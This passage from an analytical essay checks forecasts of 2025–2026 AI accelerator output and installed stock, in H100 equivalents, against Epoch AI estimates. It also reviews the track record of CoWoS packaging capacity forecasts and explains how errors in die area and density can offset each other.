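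Subtracting earlier sales gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.4 million H100e in 2023 and 2024. If that was 60 percent of the market, as Dean assumed, all makers sold about 7.4 million. Subtracting this and a few hundred thousand for 2022 from 20 million leaves about 12 million for 2025.

However, Dean forecast production, and Nvidia made many chips in 2025 that it had not yet sold. These included about 700,000 H200s and perhaps 640,000 Blackwells, together equal to about 2.2 million H100e. Production exceeded sales by less than this, because Nvidia began the year with some stock and finished some of the Blackwells in January 2026. Production was therefore probably 12 to 14 million H100e, which would make Dean's forecast about 10 to 20 percent too low. Including several smaller makers that Epoch AI leaves out would widen the gap slightly.

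Dean's figure of 18 million for the stock is between the 16 million running and the 20 million sold. The definitions also differ in which chips they count. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but it leaves out Nvidia chips from before 2022 and most other makers' chips from before 2024. The estimate of the stock has also risen quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the first release in January, before Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU capacity by more than a third.

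For 2026, Dean forecast 25 million H100e from all makers, while Epoch AI's median for Nvidia alone is 23 million. Dean's forecast looks far too low partly because Epoch AI converted chips to H100e by TPP, which counts the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. If Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators were all B300s and Rubins, about 530,000 of them would have to be Rubins to reach 23 million. The same chips would provide about 17 million H100e by 8-bit speed and about 14 million by 16-bit speed.

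| 2026 output (millions of H100e) | By highest TPP | By 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23 | 17 |
| Google | 6 | 6 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 25 |

Google's figure combines Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter, You's estimates of 1 million H100e for the second and 2 million for the third, and an assumed 2 million for the fourth. Amazon's figure assumes that the company keeps receiving Trainium2s at the rate projected for the first quarter. The table leaves out AMD and smaller makers.

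Estimating from sales growth gives a higher total for 2026. If sales measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.5-fold from 11.7 million, they would reach 29 million. Dean's forecast therefore looks anywhere from about right to 15 percent too low when measured by 8-bit speed, and about 20 percent too low when measured by highest TPP. Some of the 2026 evidence, including Nvidia's total, is still a projection.

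The choice of growth rate matters more for the stock. At Emberson's rate of 3.3-fold a year, a stock of 20 million H100 equivalents would grow to 66 million by the end of 2026, but adding 29 million in sales gives only 49 million. That rate is an average since 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023, when the stock was small. If chips take a quarter to install, the sales trend implies that about 39 million will be running at the end of the year, close to the 40 million Dean expected.

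AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which grades the group's own work, also found that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Seven of the fifteen graded predictions were about computing power, but a single error in the chip forecast could affect several of them, so they don't count as seven separate successes.

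### The record of packaging forecasts

Packaging forecasts have been much less accurate. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews past forecasts by Bajarin's firm, Creative Strategies, and others. In one from August 2023, the industry's CoWoS capacity rises from about 15,000 wafers a month to only 25,000–30,000 in 2025. The table compares this forecast and later ones with more recent figures for TSMC.

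| Forecast | Period | Wafers a month | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Second half of 2024 | 20,000–25,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| August 2023 | 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| January 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 80,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| Dean, April 2025 | End of 2025 | 75,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| Dean, April 2025 | End of 2026 | 150,000 | 90,000–110,000 (forecast) |

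Dean's rows start from 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and double each year, as in the forecast. TSMC had announced growth of only 1.6 times a year, which would have given 60,000 at the end of 2025 and 96,000 a year later. Dean was right that TSMC would exceed its plan in 2025. The table's figure for the end of 2026 is the forecast Epoch AI uses. TrendForce's range of 120,000–140,000 is higher and closer to Dean's figure.

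Bajarin calculates that the estimate for 2025 rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2 between the 2023 forecast and the one from January 2025. As he notes, only an outcome can prove a forecast wrong. The 2023 forecast was too low by a factor of about 2.5 compared with the 65,000–75,000 for the end of 2025. If it was for the year's average, which Epoch AI's figures put at about 54,000, it was too low by a factor of two.

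The later figures are also estimates, and the trade press was already forecasting 65,000–75,000 in January 2025. Chip sales give a firmer minimum. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or about 31,000 a month, which is more than the 2023 forecast for the whole industry.

The forecast had the right starting point but implied growth of about 30 percent a year. Capacity grew about 1.9-fold a year on average, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 after 16 months and 2.5 after 28. The forecaster also saw little chance that packaging would remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. Packaging was still extremely tight in early 2025 because demand had grown even faster than TSMC's capacity, which was itself far above the forecast.

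### Offsetting errors in area and density

A forecast of total capacity can be right even if its estimates of die area and performance per area are both wrong. If the area estimate is 20 percent too low and the performance per area estimate is 25 percent too high, the capacity forecast is exactly right, but making the chips will take 25 percent more silicon than expected.

Something like this may have happened to Dean's forecast for 2026, which multiplies 16 million H100-sized dies by a density of 1.64. Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators contain about 11.8 million such dies if nearly all of them have two dies each. About 2.5 million TPUs add the equivalent of another 4.3 million if each has the v7's area, and Huawei's chips add 1.7 million. The total is nearly 18 million without AMD or Amazon, so Dean's estimate of die area was at least 10 percent too low.

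Measured by 8-bit speed, those three designers' chips provide about 24 million H100e, an average density of 1.3. By this measure, Dean's density was about a quarter too high, which made Dean's total too high even though the area was too low. Measured by highest TPP, the average density is about 1.7, close to Dean's, so the low area makes the total too low.

Some changes to the inputs offset each other by arithmetic alone. For example, counting Rubin's input/output dies raises its area and lowers its performance per area by the same factor, so the computing capacity of a million Rubins stays the same while the estimate of the silicon in them rises.

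Bajarin found a similar pattern in forecasts for the whole semiconductor market. A January 2024 model overestimated that year's sales by 2.3 percent, and 2025 sales were 10.8 percent above its forecast. These errors in the total are modest, but the model did not predict how much of the growth would come from AI infrastructure and memory prices. For accelerators, an analyst can look for errors that cancel out by checking area against wafer use and performance per area against the specifications of the chips sold, instead of checking only the product of the two.
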